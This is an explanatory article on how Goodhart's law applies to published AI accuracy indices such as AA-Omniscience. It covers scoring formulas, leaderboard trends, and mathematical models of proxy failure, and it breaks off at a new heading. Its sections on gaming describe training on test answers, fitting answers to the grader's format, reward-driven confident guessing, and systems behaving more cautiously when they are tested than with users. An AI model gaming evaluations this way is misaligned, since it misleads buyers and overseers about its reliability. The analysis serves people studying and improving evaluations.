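# Goodhart's law and the gaming of published accuracy indices

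## What a published accuracy index is, and what Goodhart's law says about it

A published accuracy index ranks AI systems by how often their answers are correct, or by a score that combines correct and wrong answers. One example is AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, launched in November 2025 to measure how much these systems know and how well they recognise what they do not know. Businesses consult rankings like this when they choose an AI system, which gives developers a reason to raise their scores. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to lose its link with what it measures once people act to raise it. The worry is that scores on an accuracy index will rise while the systems' reliability improves less than the scores suggest, or not at all.

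### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

AA-Omniscience consists of short factual questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Each question is meant to be hard enough that only an expert could answer it. The answer is one exact fact, such as a date, a name or a software version number. The system has to answer without web search or other tools. Its instructions are to reply with only the answer and to be clear if it does not know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

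A second AI model then compares each reply with a reference answer and assigns one of four grades. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) illustrate the grades in *AA-Omniscience* with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "24.8" is correct and "28.0" is wrong. A reply of "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough. If the system replies that it is not certain of the value without checking a source, the grade is "not attempted". Some grading rules are strict, such as the one that marks a software version of 1.5 wrong when the reference answer is 1.5.0. Others are more lenient. If a system says that it does not know who proposed a thought experiment and then mentions two people who might have, the grade is "not attempted", whether or not one of the names is right.

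The published scores come from counting the grades. Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partially correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions, meaning the questions that the system declined to answer. Then:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score, which the 2025 paper called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A system with as many wrong answers as correct ones gets zero, and so does a system that abstains from every question.

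The hallucination rate is easy to misread. Its denominator leaves out the correct answers, so a rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of a system's answers are wrong. It means that, of the questions the system failed to get fully right, it gave a wrong answer to 60% and a partial answer or an abstention to the rest. Writing A for accuracy and H for the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the three measures fit together as follows:

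Net score = 100 × (A − H × (1 − A))

A developer can therefore raise a system's net score by getting it to answer more questions correctly or to abstain more often when it would otherwise be wrong.

### The scores since the launch

The best scores have risen a lot in a year. The launch figures below come from Jackson and colleagues. The September figures come from the last leaderboard for version 1 of the test (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*), and the December figures come from the current leaderboard (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026).

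| | November 2025 (version 1) | September 2026 (version 1) | December 2026 (version 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest net score | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Highest accuracy | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Lowest hallucination rate | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) | 4% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

The scores of 4.8 and 67 come from different versions of the test, which changed in October 2026, so the rise between them is not a single trend. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000 in version 1. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had made public, and added some new ones. It also uses a different grading model from the one in the 2025 paper. It warns that scores on the two versions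 are not directly comparable, and most systems score lower on the new one. The fairer comparison is within version 1, where the best net score rose from 4.8 to 44 in about ten months.

Which system is best also depends on which of the three measures is used. At launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. By the formula above, GPT-5 had a net score of about −10 and Grok 4 roughly zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had a higher net score than both, with an accuracy of only 36%, because it abstained more often when it did not know. The current leader shows the reverse pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Because there are only 21% of questions that it does not get fully right, its hallucination rate must be near 57%, far above the 4% of Gemini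 4 Carbon.

A new version of a system can improve on accuracy, worsen on hallucination rate and keep the same net score. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2%, against 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. The hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. The formula implies that the shares of correct and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the net score stayed level. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had similarly found that Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points of accuracy over Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate rose 14 points, to 50%, because it answered more often when uncertain. In either case, an advertisement could report the accuracy figure alone and still be truthful.

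### Who uses the index, and who can act on it

VentureBeat describes Artificial Analysis' rankings as closely watched by developers and enterprise buyers, and notes that AI companies have long cited popular benchmarks in their marketing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that competition is moving toward cost, reliability and real-world usefulness. AA-Omniscience also affects more than its own leaderboard, because Artificial Analysis includes accuracy and the hallucination rate in its broader Intelligence Index.

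A developer can first affect the score when it chooses training data. The 42 topics are public, and so are the general kinds of sources used for the questions: official documentation, legislation, and well-known reference works. A developer that wants a higher score can collect more of that material. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), presented the 600 public questions as a way to help AI companies build more factual models.

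Later, the developer decides what to submit. A single model can run at several levels of effort, and the current leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.2 separately at three of them, with net scores of 67, 65 and 64. An entry can also combine models. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a record score for Claude Fable 5, in a configuration that passed 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses this kind of fallback for requests that its safety filters flag, so there is no reason to think it was meant to raise the score. But the score is for the whole configuration, which a developer has some freedom to choose. Anthropic also had Artificial Analysis evaluate Fable 5.1 before its release. A developer that learns its score in advance could, in principle, try another version.

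Training can also raise a score without anyone intending it. Developers use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward resembles the index, training will favor whatever raises the index, including confident guessing where wrong answers carry no penalty. Finally, the system's behavior during the test can affect its score. It answers or abstains on each question just after reading an instruction that favors abstaining over error, and it may be more careful then than it is with ordinary users, who rarely give such an instruction.

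### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's 1975 paper was about British monetary policy, not tests or rankings. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Suppose a central bank notices that the money supply and spending have always moved together, so it starts to control the money supply to steer spending. Banks and their customers adjust, and the old relationship weakens even if nobody cheats. Goodhart's claim is about a correlation, and "tend to" leaves room for exceptions.

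The American psychologist Donald Campbell was concerned with the statistics that governments use to judge schools and social programs. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Heavier use also makes the indicator more likely to damage the very activity that it was supposed to track. His example was the school achievement test, which he thought could be a good indicator under normal teaching. Once scores become the goal of teaching, the test becomes a worse measure of what students know, and the teaching gets worse too. Versions of Campbell's law date back to 1969, so it arguably predates Goodhart's.

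The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version of Goodhart's law that most people now know, in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was building on a slightly earlier version by Keith Hoskin, who wrote about accountability. Her sentence is the easiest of the three to remember and the most sweeping, since it has no qualifiers such as "tend to" or "the more".

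If Goodhart's wording applies to an accuracy index, the correlation between the score and the reliability that users experience should weaken. Campbell's version adds that the index could harm the work of building AI systems, because developers might put effort into exam facts that would have been better spent elsewhere. This could happen even if everyone knew to discount the scores. Strathern's version is probably too strong if read literally, since it implies that AA-Omniscience stopped being a good measure as soon as developers began to aim at it. A measure can lose some of its value and still be better than the alternatives, so it is more useful to ask how much value it has lost.

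### Four ways for a score and reliability to come apart

None of these three wordings explains how the link breaks. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In its basic setup, a "regulator" cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold. Here the goal is reliability and the metric is the index. The regulator is anyone who selects by score, such as a business choosing a supplier or a developer choosing among its own drafts.

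**Regressional** Goodhart occurs, in the simplest model, when the metric equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for luck, so the winner is usually not as good as its score suggests. In an accuracy index, luck comes mainly from the choice of questions, since a system may happen to know a larger share of the chosen facts than of similar facts the test leaves out. If the 3,000 questions are a random sample, an accuracy of 79% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If a developer submits the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions of a system, and their luck is independent, its score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors, or 1.1 points, above its true accuracy. The real effect would be smaller because versions of the same system share most of their knowledge, but neighboring entries at the top of the accuracy ranking are only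 one point apart. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this mechanism as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

**Extremal.** A relationship that holds for ordinary scores may fail for extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its tolerance. The hallucination rate seems to behave similarly. Among systems that attempt most questions, a lower rate is a reasonable sign that a system can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. But the lowest rate in September 2026, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which is tiny by current standards, with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Small models generally store fewer facts. To reach 1%, this one must have avoided a wrong answer on nearly every question it could not get right, and the easy way to do that is to abstain almost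 all the time. Jackson and colleagues had noticed that a system could score zero by abstaining from everything, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 systems at launch. They did not consider this a practical problem, because every system they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

**Causal.** The regulator's own intervention breaks the connection between the measure and the goal. Knowledge leads to a correct reply, but a correct reply gets a good grade only if it has the right form. A developer could notice that its system loses marks for writing 1.5 instead of 1.5.0, or for giving an extra digit, and train it to match the expected level of detail. Accuracy would rise although the system had learned no new facts. The developer may have acted in good faith, and users might even like the tidier answers, but readers of the leaderboard would wrongly take the higher score to mean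 that the system knew more.

In the last mechanism, which is **adversarial**, someone with different aims knows which metric the regulator uses. Buyers want reliable systems, but a developer wants to sell its own, so if buyers choose by the index, the developer can profit by training directly on the test questions, a form of what researchers call contamination. Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of the version 1 questions for this reason. The adversarial mechanism is the closest to Campbell's law and is what people usually mean by gaming. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that it often works through the other mechanisms. For example, a developer could submit many near-identical versions to benefit from luck.

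Noise and extreme scores can mislead buyers even when every developer is honest, so catching cheats would not be enough to make an index trustworthy.

### Gaming and real improvement

Gaming means raising a score in ways that do not improve, or even worsen, the quality it stands for. It is not always clear from a developer's methods whether it is gaming a score. For example, a sample question in the AA-Omniscience grading instructions is about which county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, decided by the Arkansas Supreme Court in 1963. One developer might train its system on that question and its answer, while another might train on a large collection of Arkansas court decisions. Both systems will now answer Faulkner County, and both scores will rise by the same amount. But if someone asks about a different case, the second system has a good chance of answering correctly,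 while the first is no better than before.

Comparing the gain on the index with the gain on questions outside it shows whether the improvement carries over, and how much of it does not. If a system gains 10 points on the index but only 6 on an equally difficult set of questions that nobody had a reason to prepare for, the other 4 points are score inflation, the part of the gain that does not show up on an independent measure.

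However, it matters which untested questions we mean. If a developer gathers more text on the 42 topics and less on everything else, its system will do better on new questions about tax law or Python libraries, and perhaps worse on subjects the test does not cover. That is an improvement for an accounting firm. Jackson and colleagues chose their six domains partly because they account for 44% of US wages, so many paying customers would benefit. But the questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. A user in Brazil who asks about local regulations in Portuguese may see no improvement.

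The same reasoning applies to abstention. A system that has become better at recognising what it doesn't know should also abstain at the right times in a long conversation, not only on short exam questions that follow an instruction to be careful.

Artificial Analysis publishes one check of this kind. When it launched version 1.1, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the public questions and on the private ones, which it withholds. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. Training on the public questions would be expected to raise those scores, but developers had had little chance to train on the new public set because the company had removed all the previously published questions. The result is therefore best seen as a baseline. The two sets were about equally hard in October 2026, so a gap that opened later would be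 a sign of contamination. The check would still miss a developer that had concentrated on the 42 topics at the expense of everything else, because the public and private questions cover the same topics.

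## The view that enough pressure breaks any published index

Some researchers think that public measures normally deteriorate, and that an index that still works has not yet come under enough pressure. If they are right, fixing a single flaw in the design of AA-Omniscience would not protect it, because some ways of raising a score will be easier than building a more reliable system, and developers will eventually find them.

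### Why decay could be the normal case

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) make the most general version of the argument in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. The rats in the title are from Hanoi, where French colonial officials in 1902 paid a bounty for every rat tail. Rats without tails soon appeared in the city, and some residents began to breed rats for the money. John and colleagues find the same pattern in school tests, mating displays and the brain's response to addictive drugs. They think two conditions are enough to create the pressure: feedback, meaning that whoever does well on the measure is rewarded or selected, and a system complex enough that some ways of raising the measure do little for the goal.

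An accuracy index meets both conditions. Buyers reward high scores, and a developer can raise its score through its choice of answer format, topics or version to submit. Even a developer that means no harm will come across these shortcuts if it tries many variations and keeps the high scorers. John and colleagues admit that one part of their case, the link between complexity and failure, still needs a rigorous test.

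Measuring the goal directly would avoid the problem, but a buyer cannot observe how a system will answer next year's questions. The buyer also has to choose one system, which encourages ranking them all by a single number.

AI may be more exposed to this problem than schools or hospitals. A teacher has to notice what an exam rewards and then change the lessons. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) point out that if a benchmark feeds into the reward, training adjusts the model to it without anyone having to work out how to game the test. They call the general problem the measurement trap and describe the decay of metrics under such pressure as "structural rather than accidental".

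A high rate of retirement among AI benchmarks is only weak evidence for Goodhart's law, because a benchmark can be retired without having been gamed. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a sequence that recurs across evaluations, in which systems solve the easy items, then the hard ones, and then the benchmark is "retired or gamed". If every system answers every question correctly without gaming the test, the test can no longer rank them, but their scores are still accurate. In October 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, which was a response to progress and not necessarily to gaming.

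### A score as quality plus error

The mathematical case starts from a very simple model, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use throughout:

M = G + error

Here M is the published score and G is the true quality, such as the accuracy a system would have across all questions of the relevant kind. The error is everything else that moves the score, including luck with the questions, a well-chosen answer format and contamination. Measuring M and G as differences from the average system gives both a mean of zero.

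Suppose that G and the error are independent and normally distributed. If a system scores m, how good should we expect it to be? Let b = cov(G, M) / var(M), and split G into two parts, bM and a remainder R = G − bM. The covariance of R and M is cov(G, M) − b·var(M), which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so knowing the score tells us nothing about R, and R has a mean of zero. The expected quality is therefore bm. Because the error is independent of G, cov(G, M) equals var(G), and var(M) equals var(G) + var(error). This gives

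E[G | M = m] = m · var(G) / (var(G) + var(error))

If the two variances are equal, half of an apparent lead is real. A system that scores 10 points above the mean is on average 5 points better than the mean.

The fraction of a lead that is real depends on which systems we compare. At 79% accuracy, luck in which questions are asked gives AA-Omniscience a standard error of about 0.7 points. If true accuracy across a whole leaderboard has a standard deviation of 10 points, more than 99% of a lead is real. If true accuracy among a few leading systems has a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, half of a lead is real. An index can therefore be very good at separating strong systems from weak ones and poor at ordering the strongest.

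*Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies this model to the choice of the best-scoring candidate out of N. A fraction 1 − ρ² of the gain in score is noise, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. As the paper stresses, the amount of noise grows without bound as N rises, but the real improvement grows in the same proportion. In this simplest model, pressure therefore does not break the index, and readers only need to discount every lead by a fixed percentage.

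### The best of ten equal versions

Luck alone can still produce an impressive score. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a system, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and runs them all on a test of 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring version would therefore score about 62.4% on average, even though it is no more accurate than the other nine.

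If the developer publishes only that score, readers see a gain of 2.4 points that would disappear on new questions. The expected score of the runner-up is about 61.6%, so even the gap between the top two doesn't show that one is better than the other.

More attempts raise the expected best score, but by less and less. The expected best score is 63.9% with 100 equal versions and 65.0% with 1,000. A longer test reduces the effect. On 3,000 questions, the expected best score from ten versions is 61.4%. All these figures assume that each version's luck is independent.

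If the versions really differ, and their true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten should score about 63.4% and have an expected true accuracy of 61.7%. The published score would be 1.7 points too high, but the developer would still be right to choose that version.

### When higher scores stop helping

The model becomes more worrying when the error is not normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, separate three kinds of failure according to what happens as someone selects for higher and higher scores:

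- **Benign:** the correlation between score and quality disappears among the top scorers, but their expected quality keeps rising toward its maximum.
- **Weak:** expected quality stays below some ceiling short of the maximum, however high the scores.
- **Strong:** expected quality falls toward its minimum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier defined the weak and strong forms of the law slightly differently, calling it weak when the correlation between the measure and the goal goes to zero among top scorers and strong when that correlation turns negative.

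The benign case occurs when quality and error are independent normal variables. Top scorers all have similar scores, but their true quality still varies, so the small gaps in score explain little of the differences in quality. As a group, they are still better than everyone else. A buyer who picks any of them gets a good system, but cannot tell from the scores which one is best. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the correlation between score and quality stays useful as long as the selected share is larger than about exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of quality. If ε is one fifth, that threshold is about four in a million.

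Selecting for very high scores goes wrong when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Some people are far more than a thousand times as rich as the average person, but nobody is a thousand times as tall, because wealth has a heavy tail and height has a light one. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains why this matters. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values that are at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. Extreme values are so rare that a very high score most likely combines fairly high quality with a fairly large error. With heavy tails, a very high score most likely combines one enormous component with an ordinary one. If the error has the heavier tail, the enormous component is nearly always the error.

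Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the result for independent variables. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the expected quality of the selected systems returns to the population average. One reader of the earlier post objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that a buyer who gets an average system is no worse off than one who chose at random. By Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions, this outcome is the weak case.

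A buyer can still do harm by setting the score threshold higher than necessary, because expected quality can rise and then fall as the threshold goes up. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05, expected quality climbs to about 0.95 and stays there as the threshold rises. If the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, expected quality climbs and then drops sharply toward 0.5, which is what a random choice would give. It drops because poor candidates need larger errors to pass the threshold, and under a power law larger errors also overshoot by more, so the highest scores tend to belong to poorer candidates.

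El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive rough thresholds for scores whose errors have thick tails. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But if quality has a thicker tail than the error, the score becomes a better guide as selection tightens.

They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users come to prefer whatever it has already shown them. The measure used to choose the algorithm underestimated this effect, but its correlation with the true goal was still 0.8. Out of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one with the highest measured score scored 986 on the true goal, while the best available scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard the example as compelling evidence about practice, but it does show that even when a measure correlates highly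 with the goal across all candidates, the candidate that measures best can be far worse than the best available.

### When error and quality are linked

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of quality, which is hard to believe of a leaderboard. Developers with the best systems may also have the most staff to prepare for tests, or those with weak systems may be the most tempted to cheat. Majka and El-Mhamdi's main contribution is to drop the independence assumption.

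For normal variables, the formula becomes

E[G | M = m] = m · (var(G) + c) / (var(G) + var(error) + 2c)

where c is the covariance between quality and error. Suppose quality has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1. With no covariance, 80% of a lead is real. If better systems also tend to have more flattering errors, with c = 1, the figure falls to 71%. If weaker systems have the more flattering errors, with c = −1, it rises to 100%. This may seem odd, but gaming by weak systems narrows the gaps between scores, so a system that is still ahead is better than its lead would otherwise suggest.

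Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that the normal case stays benign with or without independence, provided that quality varies more than the error does. If the variances are instead 1 for quality and 4 for the error, and c is −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25. A system with a lead of 10 points would then be expected to be 2.5 points *worse* than average. This can happen without a heavy tail when gaming varies more than quality and is concentrated among the weakest systems.

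Their other result, on heavy tails, is an example in which large errors are most likely where quality is low. In this strong case, selecting for high scores drives expected quality down to zero, its minimum, whereas in Kwa and colleagues' theorem for independent variables it returned to the average. Surprisingly, quality falls faster when the error has a somewhat lighter tail, because an error of a given size then occurs only when quality is even lower. The outcome therefore depends on whose scores are wrong as well as on how heavy the tail is.

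Reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, provide some evidence on this point. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores two such models gave to many thousands of texts were mostly consistent with light tails. If the errors were independent of quality, training against these models should therefore have kept improving the outputs. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that too much training against a reward model eventually makes the outputs worse. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality explains the difference.

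### Whether anyone can see the breaking point coming

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can find a proxy's breaking point in advance, which would mean that a publisher cannot plan to retire an index just before it fails. They are writing about the training of general-purpose AI, and the failure they fear is humans losing control of it, but much of the argument carries over to an index. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a system as a mathematical function, so they have to optimize a proxy, and they cannot know the distribution of the gap between the proxy and the true goal, including its tail. The gap can grow along any dimension that the proxy leaves out. Maier, Maier and David therefore regard the strong case as a "plausible default" and want a limit on optimization itself, such as stopping training early or restricting the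 model's capacity.

They argue more convincingly that we don't know which case applies than that the strong case is the default. As they acknowledge, the theorems cover specific families of distributions. If we don't know the tail of the error, we can't rule out the strong case, but that is no reason to call it likely. They add that a complex goal leaves many dimensions unconstrained, which is a fair reason for pessimism about human preferences in general. An accuracy index has a much narrower goal, the share of new factual questions answered correctly, which a publisher can measure by writing new questions.

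Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment shows how such a measurement could reveal the breaking point. They used a "gold-standard" reward model to stand in for the true goal and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell, along curves that changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. They could use these curves to predict the gold score. The setup was synthetic, and no publisher has a perfect gold standard for reliability. But an audit measure, a second measure of the same quality that carries no reward, could give early warning that an index is breaking, even if it could not predict exactly when.

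Gasser and colleagues want institutions to plan for metrics that degrade, a more practical conclusion than a limit on training. Each major evaluation would have a sunset clause and lapse unless someone showed that it still tracked what it was designed to measure. Overseers would keep checking for warning signs: a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences among the top systems, test questions in training data, or gains on the benchmark without gains in real use. Before replacing a failed metric, they would ask why it had ever seemed adequate.

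Under a sunset clause, version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience would expire on a set date unless Artificial Analysis published new evidence that its scores predict accuracy elsewhere. This would be useful even if the pessimists are wrong, because an index that still works could pass the check. The warning signs are harder to use, because scores at the top will also bunch together if the leading systems have become equally good. Only the comparison with real use, or with some other audit measure, can distinguish progress from score inflation.

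### How far the theory applies to an accuracy score

The theorems about heavy tails describe what happens as scores grow without limit, but accuracy lies between 0 and 100%. Strictly speaking, a bounded error cannot have a heavy tail. The most dramatic results, such as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's proof that selection can make a goal infinitely bad, therefore don't apply to accuracy scores.

Some sources of error have heavier tails than others. The luck of which questions are chosen has a very light tail. On a test of 3,000 randomly chosen questions, the chance that luck alone raises a given system's score by 5 points or more is below one in a million. Training on leaked answers, however, could raise a system's score by 20 or 30 points at once, while most other systems have errors of a point or two. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded distribution can be *effectively* heavy-tailed if it includes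 large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well within its range.

A made-up example shows how a bounded score can go wrong. Suppose true accuracy is normally distributed across systems, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points. In 99% of systems, the score equals true accuracy. The other 1% are equally accurate on average, but contamination adds 25 points to their scores. The average true accuracy of systems that score above each threshold is as follows.

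| Systems scoring above | Average true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 65% | 67% |
| 70% | 68% |
| 75% | 62% |
| 80% | 62% |

A buyer who insists on a score above 80% gets almost only contaminated systems, and does worse than one who accepts 70%. If mainly weak systems had trained on the answers, the buyer could end up with a system below the average of 60%. So the bounds on accuracy do not make an index safe. But they mean the risk depends on how many systems have very large errors and whether those systems are good or bad, which a publisher can investigate, rather than on the shape of an infinite tail.

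Harm can also come from limited resources, without any extreme errors. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled this in 2021, and *Against proxy*, a philosophy paper, uses their model to ask when maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* summarizes the model: people value several features of the world, and improving any one of them always uses up some of a fixed budget. If the optimizer's objective includes only some of the features, it sacrifices the rest. A developer that moved its whole budget to exam facts would fit this description. But the comment also points out that the assumption of constant tradeoffs is severe, since some improvements help on several fronts at once. Better training data, for example, can raise a system's score on AA-Omniscience and also make it more useful to people who have never heard of the index.

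If pressure reliably broke every index, the benchmarks that developers care about most should make models look more capable than other benchmarks do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares two estimates of models' general capability, one using benchmarks on which at least one leading AI company has publicly reported a score and the other using benchmarks on which none has. The estimates differed little more than they did when the benchmarks were divided at random. The test is rough, because a company can prepare for a benchmark without publishing its score, and a combined estimate can hide one badly inflated index among several sound ones. Still, one would expect a larger difference if every popular benchmark had already failed.

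Even some pessimistic sources do not claim that enough pressure breaks every index. John and colleagues write that the pressure "does not guarantee failure", and that some proxies stay informative while everyone's scores inflate. They expect a measure to diverge less from its goal when whoever relies on it also suffers from its mistakes. A company that buys a high-scoring system and finds it unreliable has a reason to look elsewhere next time, and a publisher whose rankings keep misleading its readers may lose them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing an imperfect proxy will cause a catastrophe, but it also proves that a suitable proxy improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against inferring that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger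 optimization always makes things worse.

Under the theory, whether pressure breaks an index depends on how large the errors are and which systems have them. If errors are modest and not concentrated among the weakest systems, the index remains useful for choosing a good system, although it can no longer order the best ones. If a few systems have very large errors, the top of the ranking is the worst place to look for a good one. Strathern's version of the law describes only some of these cases, and a publisher has a real chance of avoiding them if it can keep large errors rare or make them hurt a system more than they help it.

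## The view that the scoring rule is at fault and can be repaired

The theory of decay concerns what happens when developers optimize for a given score. Other researchers blame the way most tests count answers. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a system that guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains, even if nobody cheats. These researchers propose a rule that gives the best score to a system that answers when it has good reason to and otherwise abstains. Much of the theory comes from weather forecasters, who encountered the problem in the 1880s.

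### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. He reported that more than 95% of them were correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
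| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

Finley made 95 errors and a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have made 51, but Finley's forecasts were still useful. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and fewer than 1% of his forecasts of no tornado. The percentage of correct forecasts doesn't reflect this because a missed tornado and a false alarm lower it equally. A warning therefore raises the expected score only if a tornado is more likely than not, so Finley's warnings lowered his score on average.

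Critics soon proposed other measures. Gilbert subtracted the hits that chance alone would produce, which gave Finley a score of 0.216 out of a possible 1. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had predicted and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he had given a false alarm, which gave 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. A forecaster who never warns gets zero on both measures.

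These measures created their own incentives. Peirce's adds 1/51 to the score for each tornado correctly forecast and subtracts only 1/2,752 for each false alarm, so a warning raises the expected score whenever the chance of a tornado is above about 1.8%. A forecaster who wanted a high score would have warned far more often than Finley did. Whether that is too often depends on how much a false alarm harms the public, which the formula doesn't measure.

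### Brier's score and honest probabilities

When a forecast must be yes or no, the scoring rule determines how likely an event must be before the forecaster should say yes. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted forecasters to state a probability instead. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather.

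His score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. If a forecaster states a probability *r* of rain, and *x* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, then

Penalty = (r − x)²

The final score is the average penalty over all forecasts, and lower is better. (Brier also added the squared gap for "no rain", so his figures are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. The expected penalty for stating *r* is

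0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 0.7 probability, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21. Stating 0.5 or 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and claiming certainty that the event will happen raises it to 0.30.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *r* and *x*, rather than its square, a forecaster who was 70% sure would have an expected penalty of 0.7 × (1 − *r*) + 0.3 × *r* = 0.7 − 0.4*r*. This is lowest at *r* = 1, so the forecaster would minimize it by claiming to be certain.

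Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if doing so always makes the expected score worse. Brier's score is strictly proper, as is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgement Open uses Brier's score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

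Finley would have done better under a proper scoring rule. Suppose he had stated a 28% chance of a tornado whenever he issued a warning and 0.85% the rest of the time. His squared errors would have totaled about 43, against 51 for someone who always said 0%. He could not have known those exact frequencies in advance, but his knowledge would have improved his score instead of worsening it.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

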